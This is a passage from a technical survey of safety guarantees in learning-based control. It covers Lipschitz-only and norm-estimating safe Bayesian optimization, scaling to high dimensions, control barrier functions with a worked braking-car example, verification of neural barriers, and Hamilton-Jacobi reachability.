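LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is Fiedler and colleagues' answer. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing promising inputs but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After measuring y at an input x, LoSBO certifies every x′ that satisfies

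y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E as the lower bound at x, which is valid because the noise never exceeds E. If L and E are correct, no trial is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows a failure with probability δ. The kernel, the length scale and β can be wrong without affecting safety, so the designer can tune them during the run.

LoSBO replaces the norm bound and the correct kernel with a slope limit and a noise limit. Engineers can interpret a slope limit more easily than a norm bound, because it is the most that comfort or performance can change when a setting moves by one unit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations.

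A slope limit that is too low is still dangerous. In the earlier example, SafeOpt had a lower bound of 0.9 at x = 0, a threshold of 0 and L = 2, so it certified every input within 0.45 of x = 0. LoSBO would certify the same inputs after a measurement of 1.0 with E = 0.1. If the true Lipschitz constant is 4, only inputs within 0.9/4 = 0.225 are certain to be safe, and the function could be as low as −0.9 at x = 0.45. Both algorithms may well try 0.45 next, because they tend to choose inputs at the edge of the certified range, which can expand it most.

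Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which no user could do, so their experiments don't test this risk. LoSBO's perfect safety record confirms the proof but doesn't show that users can choose a valid L. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is not trivial to find in practice.

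LoSBO also has smaller drawbacks. SafeOpt can narrow its interval at an input by measuring there repeatedly, but LoSBO subtracts the full E from every measurement. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so any E is an approximation in that case. A safe input near the threshold can also produce a reading below it, which might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid these false alarms. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that it doesn't on some unusual functions, although they saw no such case in their tests.

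### Estimating the norm from measurements

Other researchers keep the norm but try to learn it during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts with a small neural network trained on artificial functions whose norms are known. The network predicts the true norm from the norm of the Gaussian process's current estimate and a measure of how densely the program has sampled.

PACSBO then checks the prediction by generating many random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculating their norms. It accepts the network's prediction as B if the prediction is at least their average norm plus a statistical margin. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

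The guarantee on B holds only if the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true norm. That average depends partly on the limit the designer sets on the functions' coefficients, so the designer has to guess this limit instead of B. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the coefficient limit is too small. PACSBO tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum without a failure, but the PACSBO paper leaves a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to later work.

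The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gives such a proof under a different assumption. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and ranks them by norm. With their settings, it can discard roughly the 80 largest norms and use the next one as the bound B. If the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms, B is large enough with probability at least 0.9. With the usual δ of 0.01, a whole run then stays safe with probability at least 0.89. This guarantee holds only with 99% confidence, because the program might draw an unlucky set of random functions.

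Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced a particular robot's safety function, if there is one, so the random functions amount to a Bayesian prior chosen by the designer. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. However, they built those functions from random kernel bumps, much like the functions the method generates, so the test shows little about other kinds of functions.

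Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm more rigorously, but their method suits a different situation. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the simplest curve through each set of points, and extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. Recent theorems describe how quickly these norms should converge. For the sine wave with a norm of 21.19, the estimated upper bound was 21.29. In one of the other tests, the bound was below the true norm by less than 0.0001.

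This works only if the program can measure the function safely and without noise at any point. That is realistic when the function is a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation, since they can run the slow program offline as often as they like. The method doesn't help with a patient's response to stimulation, because anyone who could sample that response densely and safely would not need a safe optimizer.

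*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the norm. The designer specifies a set of building-block functions and a probability distribution for their weights. The program draws many combinations that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each input as its interval. The building blocks can include sudden jumps, which SafeOpt's smooth kernels rule out, but the designer has to believe that the true function behaves like one more draw from the same distribution.

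The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's because it applies to each trial separately. In the experiments, each trial was safe with probability at least 0.9, again subject to a small chance of an unlucky draw. Over 20 trials, failure probabilities of up to 0.1 each can add up to certainty, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation during the whole run. The method did tune a real pendulum for 20 trials without a violation. Its creators have not yet studied what happens when the chosen distribution is wrong.

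Many researchers still assume the bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the usual assumptions about noise but assumes the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on how far the true dynamics differ from a prior model.

### Accepting some unsafe trials

A designer who can't defend any belief about the function's shape can stop requiring zero failures. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the fraction of unsafe trials to a chosen level α. Conformal prediction calibrates a model's uncertainty from its record of errors. In the online version, the program adjusts its intervals to be more cautious after unsafe trials and less cautious after safe ones.

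Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any constraint function, smooth or not. If observations of safety are exact, the fraction of unsafe trials is at most α at the end of the run. If they are noisy, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the designer knows a bound on how often large noise occurs. This is consistent with the argument that data alone cannot certify an untried input, because the method doesn't certify individual inputs. A learner can always count its failures and return to the safe seed when it reaches the limit.

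With α = 0.05 and 100 trials, up to five trials may be unsafe. The limit counts all failures equally, so a slightly uncomfortable stimulation pattern counts as much as a seriously harmful one. The method therefore suits problems where a failure, such as a pendulum falling over, is tolerable. It does not allow α = 0, which most safe Bayesian optimization aims for.

Designers can also learn the prior from earlier, similar tasks, a technique called meta-learning. A clinic could use many past patients' responses to learn a kernel for the next patient. The designer then doesn't need to guess the settings of the Gaussian process but has to assume that the new task resembles the old ones. An unusually sensitive patient would violate this assumption, and the difference might show up only in an unsafe trial. Zhang and colleagues note that the meta-learning method they reviewed has no formal safety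 guarantee.

### What happens as dimensions are added

The examples so far have one or two adjustable settings. SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every candidate on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of settings, or dimensions. With ten points per axis, a grid in d dimensions has 10^d candidates. The table also shows how much of the space one measurement at the center can certify if every setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the measurement certifies everything within a distance of 0.45, as in the earlier example.

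| Dimensions | Candidates on the grid | Share of the space certified by one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 6 | 1 million | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.09% |
| 20 | 10^20 | 0.0000003% |

In ten dimensions, just storing an upper and a lower bound for each candidate takes about 160 gigabytes. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit for grid-based methods at about three dimensions.

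A coarser grid saves memory but can stop exploration. A budget of 10,000 candidates allows 100 points per axis in two dimensions but only three in eight dimensions, with adjacent points 0.5 apart. If a measurement certifies only the points within 0.45 of it as safe, it certifies no other candidate, and the safe set never grows beyond the seed.

The certified distance may also shrink as the dimension grows. If safety can fall by 2 per unit along each of ten axes, it can fall by 2√10, or about 6.3, per unit along a diagonal. A margin of 0.9 at a point then certifies only the inputs within about 0.14 of it.

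However, the program only has to find a safe route from the seed to a good input, not certify the whole space, and no two points in a ten-dimensional unit cube are more than about 3.2 units apart. The difficulty is finding the right direction with few trials, and the methods for higher dimensions differ mainly in how they do this.

### Searching along lines, in cubes and in balls

LineBO, which Johannes Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, picks a line through the space, runs safe Bayesian optimization along it, and then picks another. Each line needs only about a hundred candidates, however many dimensions the space has. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that LineBO's test problems typically have 10 to 100 parameters, but that it often needs hundreds of trials and sometimes more than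 a thousand. That many trials is acceptable in a fast simulation, but usually not on a machine that takes several minutes per trial and wears out a little each time.

Wang and colleagues instead change the kernel. An ordinary squared exponential kernel treats two inputs as related only if they are close in every dimension. Their method, SafeCtrlBO, uses an additive kernel, which sums separate kernels for single settings, pairs of settings and larger groups. If two inputs share the value of one setting, a measurement at the first tells us something about the second, even when their other settings are far apart. The designer has to believe that much of the function's behavior comes from individual settings and small groups. This belief can mislead the program if a dangerous region depends on a particular combination of many settings.

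SafeCtrlBO also simplifies exploration by testing the most uncertain input on the boundary of the safe set, without calculating which inputs could expand it. Wang and colleagues used it to tune six gains across three controllers on an electric motor, and report that it found good settings in fewer trials than earlier safe methods. Their theoretical bound on the number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d. It is proportional to (β√d/ε)^d, where ε is the desired accuracy, which comes to nearly 900 billion for d = 6, β = 4 and ε = 0.1. Like SafeOpt's bound, it is far too loose for planning, but it gives no theoretical reason to expect exploration to stay fast as settings are added.

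The 2025 method of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues handles high dimension by working locally. It draws several cubes of increasing size around each tested input, and estimates a norm and lays a grid separately in each. The grids can be fine because the cubes are small, and the norms may be smaller than the norm over the whole space. The researchers tested the method on six simulated robots and vehicles. They trained a controller in one simulation, then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind, and the method had to learn a constant correction for each control input. It improved performance on all six, including one with six control inputs and one with eight, without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt barely explored in those two cases, even with a small norm bound, because its grid was too coarse.

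LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, doesn't use a grid. Each measurement in LoSBO certifies a ball of inputs around the measured one as safe, so after 50 trials the safe set is a union of about 50 balls. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball with an ordinary gradient method and tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound. It has LoSBO's safety guarantee and needs the same two numbers, L and E. A similar selection rule sometimes got stuck in Sui and colleagues' experiments, but in Fiedler and colleagues' one-dimensional tests, LoS-GP-UCB did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with a valid β.

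Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoS-GP-UCB on standard test functions in two and six dimensions and on a ten-dimensional function. The ten-dimensional test was fairly easy because the function has a single smooth peak and each run began less than half a unit from it. They again computed the Lipschitz constant from the function itself, evaluated on a fine grid.

Methods from 2026 have not removed these limits. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues ran a pendulum experiment with two settings and 10,201 candidates, and they list scaling up as future work. Wenzel and colleagues' norm estimator needs a dense grid, which they say restricts it to low dimensions for now. They tested it in at most two dimensions, where the finest grid already had 6,561 points.

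Bayesian optimization works in far more dimensions when it has no safety constraints. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions. They applied a geometric transformation to the inputs and then used a linear kernel, which models the function as a weighted sum. Few of the functions in such problems are linear, but the model only has to point the optimizer toward better inputs, and a wrong prediction wastes one trial. In safe Bayesian optimization, the same wrong prediction could lead the program to certify an unsafe input and try it.

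## Control barrier functions: a boundary the system can always turn back from

Safe Bayesian optimization treats a whole trial as one input with one safety value, while a control barrier function checks each action as the system moves. It relies on a model of how the system moves and a boundary from which the system can always turn back, rather than on a belief about smoothness.

### The barrier condition

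Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the action, such as a set of motor forces. The function f describes how the state drifts when u is zero, and g describes how the action changes that drift, with an effect proportional to u.

The designer then chooses a function h. In this section the safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. It must exclude every failure state. As the system moves, h changes at the rate

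ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h(x) lists how steeply h changes with each component of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, some available action achieves

ḣ ≥ −α·h(x)

for a positive number α that the designer picks. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the condition is not simply ḣ ≥ 0. That rule would forbid the system from ever reducing its safety margin, so a car could never approach anything. Under the weaker rule, h may fall quickly while it is large but must fall more and more slowly as it nears zero.

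Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the condition. Then h never falls faster than a quantity that decays exponentially at rate α, which gives

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−αt)

If the system starts in the safe set, the right side is never negative, so the system never leaves the set. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. If h starts at 10 and α is 1, h is at least about 3.7 after one second and about 0.5 after three.

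This guarantee has no time limit, yet the controller only has to check the current state and action, because the designer already accounted for future behavior when choosing h. The requirement that the system start where h ≥ 0 plays the same role as the safe seed in Bayesian optimization.

### A barrier for the braking car

The car from the first section has two state variables, its distance d to the wall and its speed v. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed falls at the braking rate b, which is at most a = 8 m/s². A negative b means the driver is accelerating.

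The function h = d does not work as a barrier, even though the car has crashed when d is negative. Its derivative is ḣ = −v, which does not contain b. Braking changes the speed immediately and the distance only later, so the driver's action at a given instant cannot affect whether the condition −v ≥ −αd holds at that instant. With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition holds until the car is 20 meters from the wall. A filter using this barrier would allow full acceleration up to that point, although the car needs 25 meters to stop. The barrier condition needs a function of relative degree one, but h = d has relative degree two, meaning that it must be differentiated twice before the action appears.

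Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Its rate of change is ḣ = −v + (v/a)·b, which does contain the braking. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for b gives

b ≥ a·(1 − αh/v)

At 35 meters and 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 25 meters and h is 10. The rate of change of h is −20 + 2.5b, and with α = 1 it must be at least −10, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The table shows the required braking at other distances for the same speed and α.

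| Distance to wall | h | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 | Acceleration of at most 6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | No acceleration |
| 35 m | 10 | Braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 27 m | 2 | Braking of at least 7.2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | Full braking, 8 m/s² |
| 20 m | −5 | Braking of 10 m/s², which the car cannot do |

The formula also proves that this barrier is valid. While h is zero or more, the required braking never exceeds a, so the driver can always comply. Some definitions, including the one Guerrier and colleagues give, also require the condition to hold outside the safe set. There, the condition forces h to rise, so a system pushed over the boundary by a gust returns to the safe set. The car cannot return, because a crash is unavoidable once h is negative.

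The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 35 meters, α = 0.5 requires braking of 6 m/s² and α = 2 requires none. A large α comes closer to the perfect filter, which waits until the last possible moment, but leaves less room for error. With α = 20 and the car moving at 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking until h falls to 1. If the controller updates ten times a second, the car covers 2 meters between updates, and h can go from 1.01 to −0.99 before the filter reacts. The theorem assumes continuous control, so it doesn't cover this case.

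### Changing the proposed action as little as possible

A safety filter built on a barrier takes a proposed action and looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition. At every instant it solves

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α·h(x), with u within the actuator limits.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a squared objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine. Standard solvers handle such problems in real time. If a learning program at 35 meters proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. If it proposes braking at 6 m/s², the filter passes the action on unchanged. The learning program can therefore explore at random, and the filter intervenes only near the boundary.

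The number of state variables hardly affects the problem the filter has to solve. A four-rotor drone's motion takes 12 numbers to describe, but the drone has only four inputs, its total thrust and three torques. Near ten obstacles, with one barrier for each, the filter solves a problem with four unknowns and ten barrier constraints.

The filter minimizes the change at each instant, which may not minimize the total change over a whole journey. Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter that would minimize the total over all future time, but they note that this would require knowing every future proposal. In their pendulum simulation, a cruder filter passed on every proposal until the pendulum reached the boundary and then switched to a backup controller, which made the motor's torque jump rapidly back and forth. A barrier avoids this by tightening its requirement gradually.

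Designers usually tune α by trial, and a bad value can make the filter useless or dangerous. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the tuning. The method keeps a barrier in the control loop and adjusts α and other settings between runs with a form of safe Bayesian optimization. Its safety proof assumes a bounded RKHS norm, so the designer again has to supply the bound, which nobody knows how to do.

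### What the designer has to know

The program computes only the action. The designer must supply the functions f and g, the actuator limits and a valid h, and give the controller an accurate measurement of the state.

An error in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. On a wet road, the car might brake at no more than 5 m/s² and need 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s. At 35 meters a crash would already be unavoidable, but a filter built for a dry road would still compute h = 10 and accept gentle braking.

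Robust barriers allow for such errors by requiring the condition to hold under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. Suppose a slope or a tailwind can reduce the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s². The designer then has to redefine h using the 7 m/s² that the car can always achieve, because under the old h the tightened condition would require the car to brake at 9 m/s² when h = 0, which is more than it can. At 20 m/s the stopping distance becomes 28.6 meters, h at 35 meters drops to 6.4, and the filter requires braking of 5.75 m/s². The extra caution applies even when the road is flat and there is no wind.

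Guerrier and colleagues also describe methods that learn the disturbance from data with a Gaussian process and tighten the condition by the model's uncertainty. The guarantee is then probabilistic and depends on an assumption about how smooth the disturbance is, as well as on the barrier.

### When no action satisfies the condition

The car's barrier was easy to find because stopping distance has a simple formula. For more complicated machines, engineers often start from an obvious function like distance and build a high-order barrier from it. For the car, they would define a second function

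ψ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v

and impose the barrier condition on ψ, with its own constant α₂. Braking appears in the rate of change of ψ, so the filter has something to control. The resulting requirement is

b ≥ (α₁ + α₂)·v − α₁α₂·d

If the system can always meet this condition, both ψ and d stay non-negative. But the construction does not take the car's braking limit into account. With both constants at 1, a car doing 20 m/s when d is 30 meters would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than it can do, so the quadratic program has no solution. The car could still stop within 25 meters by braking at 8 m/s².

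Smaller constants avoid the impossible braking demand. If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, α₁ = 0.4 keeps the required braking within 8 m/s² wherever ψ and d are non-negative. But the car must then be at least 50 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) state that, in general, high-order barriers give a systematic way to construct a constraint but don't guarantee that the actuators can satisfy it.

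Barriers that are each valid alone can also conflict. If a truck is following the car closely, a second barrier might limit braking to 3 m/s² while stopping before the wall requires 4, so no action satisfies both. Engineers often let the program violate one constraint at a high penalty, which keeps the filter running but gives up the guarantee for that constraint. Bhave and Khound assume that one action can satisfy all the barriers at once, and they note that whether such an action exists is a separate, open question for any given system.

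### Learning a barrier from examples

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that constructing a barrier is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. If a system has few state variables, engineers can use reachability analysis to compute the largest safe set and derive a barrier from it. If the dynamics are polynomial, they can search for a polynomial barrier with convex optimization. For other systems, many researchers now train a neural network to act as h.

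In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a barrier network and a controller network together. Their example is a car that moves at constant speed and steers to follow a straight path. They sampled the possible starting states, the unsafe states and the whole operating range, using a grid of 256 by 256 points for the last. The known dynamics give ḣ directly at each sampled state, so they didn't need to simulate any driving.

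The training loss has a term for each thing a barrier must do. With the sign convention used here, the network pays a penalty

- when h is not clearly positive at a starting state
- when h is not clearly negative at an unsafe state
- when h is close to zero and the controller's action does not make it rise.

The networks were tiny, with ten hidden neurons for the barrier and five for the controller. The researchers trained them until the loss reached zero, then ran a separate formal check.

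In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use similar terms but train only the barrier. Their third term penalizes a state if even the best available action fails the barrier condition. They first train the network to separate safe from unsafe states, then gradually add the barrier condition. They also give extra weight to the unsafe states that the network rates as safest.

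If states are labeled safe whenever no failure has happened yet, the braking car at 20 meters and 20 m/s is labeled safe. One term then pushes h up at that state, while the barrier term pushes it down because no action can prevent the crash. Zhao and colleagues avoid this conflict by requiring h to be positive only at the starting states, which the designer believes the controller can keep safe.

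Guerrier and colleagues survey methods that learn from expert demonstrations instead. Recordings of a skilled driver contain safe states and the actions that kept the car safe, but few or no unsafe states. The learner therefore has to infer where the danger begins, for instance by treating the states just outside the recorded region as unsafe. This assumption is cautious, and the resulting safe set can be no larger than the region the expert visited.

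### Why a low loss is not a proof

A loss of zero means the network meets the conditions at every sampled state. The theorem requires them at every state, and the network could still fail to meet them between samples, as with the earlier function g′.

Such failures are easy to miss in high dimensions. Suppose the barrier condition fails in a small cube that spans one-tenth of the range of each variable. With 12 variables, the cube fills one trillionth of the space, and ten million uniform random samples would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. The system may be much more likely to enter the cube, because a controller that maximizes reward often drives it to the boundary of the safe set.

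One way to close the gaps is to use a slope limit, as LoSBO does. Let q(x) be the amount by which the best action satisfies the barrier condition at x, so that the barrier is valid where q is non-negative. If q is at least 0.1 at every sample and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it cannot be negative within 0.01 of a sample. The samples therefore have to cover the space with no point farther than 0.01 from one of them. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any variable, this takes 50 samples per variable:

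| State variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 6.25 million |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

Unlike a user of LoSBO, the designer can calculate a valid limit from the network's weights and the known dynamics, although that limit may be far too high.

### Verifying a network without a grid

Zhao and colleagues gave their trained barrier to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a state violating a logical formula or proves that none exists. If the solver finds a violation, researchers can add it to the training data and train again. The solver's running time grows quickly with the network's size and the number of state variables.

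Other methods exploit the structure of ReLU networks, whose neurons output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. For a given pattern of active neurons, the network is linear, so ∇h is constant and easy to check. But a network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ such patterns. Only those on the boundary h = 0 matter, and *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) trains the network to have fewer patterns on that boundary.

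An earlier exact method also had to examine every combination of boundary regions that meet, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of regions. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that checking each boundary region by itself is enough. Their condition is exact, so if the check fails anywhere, the barrier is invalid. Many other methods only approximate the condition, so their checks may fail just because the approximation was too coarse. The theorem describes a system with no free action, so it applies once the designer has fixed the controller.

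Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and calculate linear upper and lower bounds on h, its gradient and the dynamics in each one. If the worst case within these bounds satisfies the barrier condition, the whole region passes. If the bounds are inconclusive, the program splits the region in two and tries again. Most splits happen where h or q is close to zero.

On two benchmarks this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the SMT solver dReal on the same networks. On two others dReal ran out of time, while the new method needed 25 and 145 seconds. The researchers used a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card several years old. The tests included a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables. The slowest of the six benchmarks took 36 minutes and used about 3 million regions.

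### The largest verified systems

Most aircraft and robots have more than four state variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and its certificate for a four-rotor drone with ten state variables. Training took under ten minutes, excluding compilation. The certificate proves that nearby trajectories converge, a property called contraction, throughout a ten-dimensional region. Contraction keeps a drone close to a planned path but does not define a boundary around obstacles. The method checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n state variables, which is 1,024 for this drone but more than a billion for a system with 30.

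Bhave and Khound trained a barrier for a drone's full 12-variable state. To make it work on any map without retraining, they give the network the drone's state relative to a single obstacle, and the filter evaluates the network once per obstacle. They prove that a barrier valid in relative coordinates holds for every obstacle on every map until the drone leaves the region where they checked the barrier.

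The theorem requires the relative coordinates to contain enough information to predict their own rate of change, or at least to bound what is missing. It is easy to choose coordinates that fail this requirement. An aircraft flying up toward an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one flying down can use its engines and may be able to brake much harder. Coordinates that record distance and speed but not the direction of the obstacle don't distinguish these cases, and a simulated planar aircraft using such coordinates flew into obstacles.

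For the 12-variable drone, Bhave and Khound found coordinates that lose nothing, and the barrier worked on new maps. But they checked the barrier only at sampled states, and they describe the result as a statistical estimate. Their controller also has safeguards for the delay between updates, which the theory doesn't cover.

A stronger prior makes much larger systems tractable. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) considers monotone systems, in which a higher state and a higher input always lead to a higher next state. The braking car is an example if its position is measured toward the wall. A car that is farther ahead, faster and accelerating harder than another will still be farther ahead and faster a moment later. The failure set must also be upper-closed, meaning that if a state is a failure, every higher state is too. The wall meets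 this condition because any position beyond it is also a crash.

These two beliefs let one check cover a whole box of states. The box has a lowest corner, with the car farthest back and slowest, and a highest corner, with the car farthest ahead and fastest. If the certificate classifies the lowest corner as safe, a simulator must show that the highest corner leads to a state also classified as safe. Every other state in the box lies between the two corners, and its successor lies between their successors. The check also requires the network to be monotone, which Alavi and colleagues ensure through its design.

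Their largest example is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with the layout of a power-grid test case. The method certified a controller for it in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries. It also certified a traffic model with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. The researchers used a population model to compare the method with an SMT-based tool and a method based on Lipschitz constants. With two species, all three succeeded, but the Lipschitz method needed a million samples and the new method needed nine. With three species, neither older method finished within 12 hours.

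| System | State variables | Time | What the researchers established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole (Vertovec and colleagues) | 4 | At most 36 minutes | A valid barrier |
| Drone (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Under 10 minutes, with training | Contraction, but no barrier |
| Drone (Bhave and Khound) | 12 | – | A barrier that passed checks at sampled states |
| Traffic network (Alavi and colleagues) | 1,000 | 9 minutes | A valid barrier, if the system is monotone |
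| Oscillator network (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 | 13 minutes | A valid barrier, if the system is monotone |

The jump from 12 variables to thousands comes mainly from the monotonicity assumption. A drone flying among trees has no upper-closed failure set, because a position farther to the right may be safely past the tree. Alavi and colleagues argue that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but all their test systems were already monotone. Their proof that the number of queries grows only linearly also assumes that the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension. Even a two-variable traffic model needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate looked only one step ahead.

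### Carrying a barrier from a latent space back to the real system

Another way to deal with many variables is to compress them. An encoder E, often a neural network, turns the real state x into a short vector z = E(x) in a latent space. The designer builds a model of how z changes over time and finds a barrier h for that model. Researchers have tried this with camera images and have applied a related idea to the internal activations of language models. But a barrier for the latent model guarantees nothing about the real system unless the model is accurate enough, and Lutkus and colleagues calculate how accurate it has to be.

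Let γ be the largest error of the latent model, meaning the greatest difference, over all relevant real states, between how fast z actually moves and how fast the model predicts it will move. Let L be the steepest slope of h. An error of γ in the motion of z can change ḣ by at most Lγ. If h satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, then in the real system

ḣ ≥ −α·h − Lγ

Adding the constant Lγ/α to h gives a function that satisfies the original barrier condition exactly. By the same argument as before, this new function never becomes negative if it starts non-negative. The real system therefore stays where

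h(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α

The model error lets the system drift past the latent boundary, but by no more than Lγ/α as measured by h. If the designer places the boundary so that this extra strip also contains no unsafe points, the real system is safe.

A latent point counts as unsafe if even one unsafe real state maps to it, so an encoder that maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same point shrinks the usable region. An encoder can also discard information the model needs. If it kept the braking car's distance but dropped its speed, no latent model could predict how fast the distance shrinks. If speeds range from 0 to 30 m/s, the best constant guess could be off by up to 15 m/s.

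Lutkus and colleagues give an example with two cars, one of them controlled. Each car has a position and a heading, six variables in all. The encoder reduces these to three: the two components of the relative position and the controlled car's heading. The latent barrier is the distance between the cars minus 5, so L is 1. An unmodeled disturbance can push the controlled car at a speed of up to 1, so γ is 1. With α = 2, the cars can come at most 0.5 closer than the intended distance of 5, so they always stay at least 4.5 apart. In a simulation where the disturbance constantly pushed the controlled car toward the other, the cars stayed at least that far apart.

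The researchers chose this encoder and set the disturbance bound by hand, so they knew γ exactly. With a learned encoder, γ depends on the largest error over every relevant state, and checking only sampled states can underestimate it. Lutkus and colleagues also trained an encoder that compresses the cart-pole's four variables to two, and used a similar theorem about stability instead of safety. They estimated γ as 0.0183 and L as 25.6 by checking a grid of points, which they say does not rigorously verify the system.

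## Reachability analysis: computing which states lead to failure

With reachability analysis, a computer derives the safe boundary that a designer using a control barrier function has to find and then verify. Its user supplies the failure set, a model of how the system moves under every action, and bounds on disturbances such as wind. The computer works out every state from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form what this section calls the safe set, which is the largest set in which the system can still avoid failure.

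*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses air traffic as an example. The failure set contains every state in which two aircraft have lost separation, meaning they are within five miles of each other horizontally. The unsafe region is larger because it also includes states in which the aircraft are farther apart but closing too fast to turn away in time.

### From a margin to a safety value

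The designer describes the failure set with a margin function l(x), which is negative only in failure states. It is usually the distance to the boundary of the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside the set. For the braking car, l is the distance to the wall, d. The margin measures only the current distance to failure, so l is 20 when the car is 20 meters from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

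The safety value function V takes the future into account:

V(x) = max over policies of (min over time of l)

The inner part is the smallest margin the system ever has if it starts at x and follows a given policy. V(x) is the largest of these minimums across all policies. If V(x) is zero or more, some policy keeps the system out of the failure set forever; otherwise, every policy fails.

The car's best policy is to brake fully at once. Its margin is then smallest when it stops, after v²/(2a) meters, so

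V = d − v²/(2a)

In the previous section, the designer had to find this barrier by hand. Here the designer can start from l = d, and the calculation subtracts the stopping distance. V is the distance left when the car stops or, if negative, how much more distance the car needed to stop in time.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives the standard definition of the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which, whatever the controller does, some permitted disturbance brings the system into the failure set within a time horizon T. The car at 20 meters and 20 m/s is outside the tube for T = 1 second, since after a second of full braking it is still 4 meters from the wall. It is inside the tube for T = 2 seconds. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the tube stops growing at T = 2.5 seconds, because the car takes that long to stop from 20 m/s. A designer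 who chose a shorter horizon would certify as safe some states from which a crash is unavoidable.

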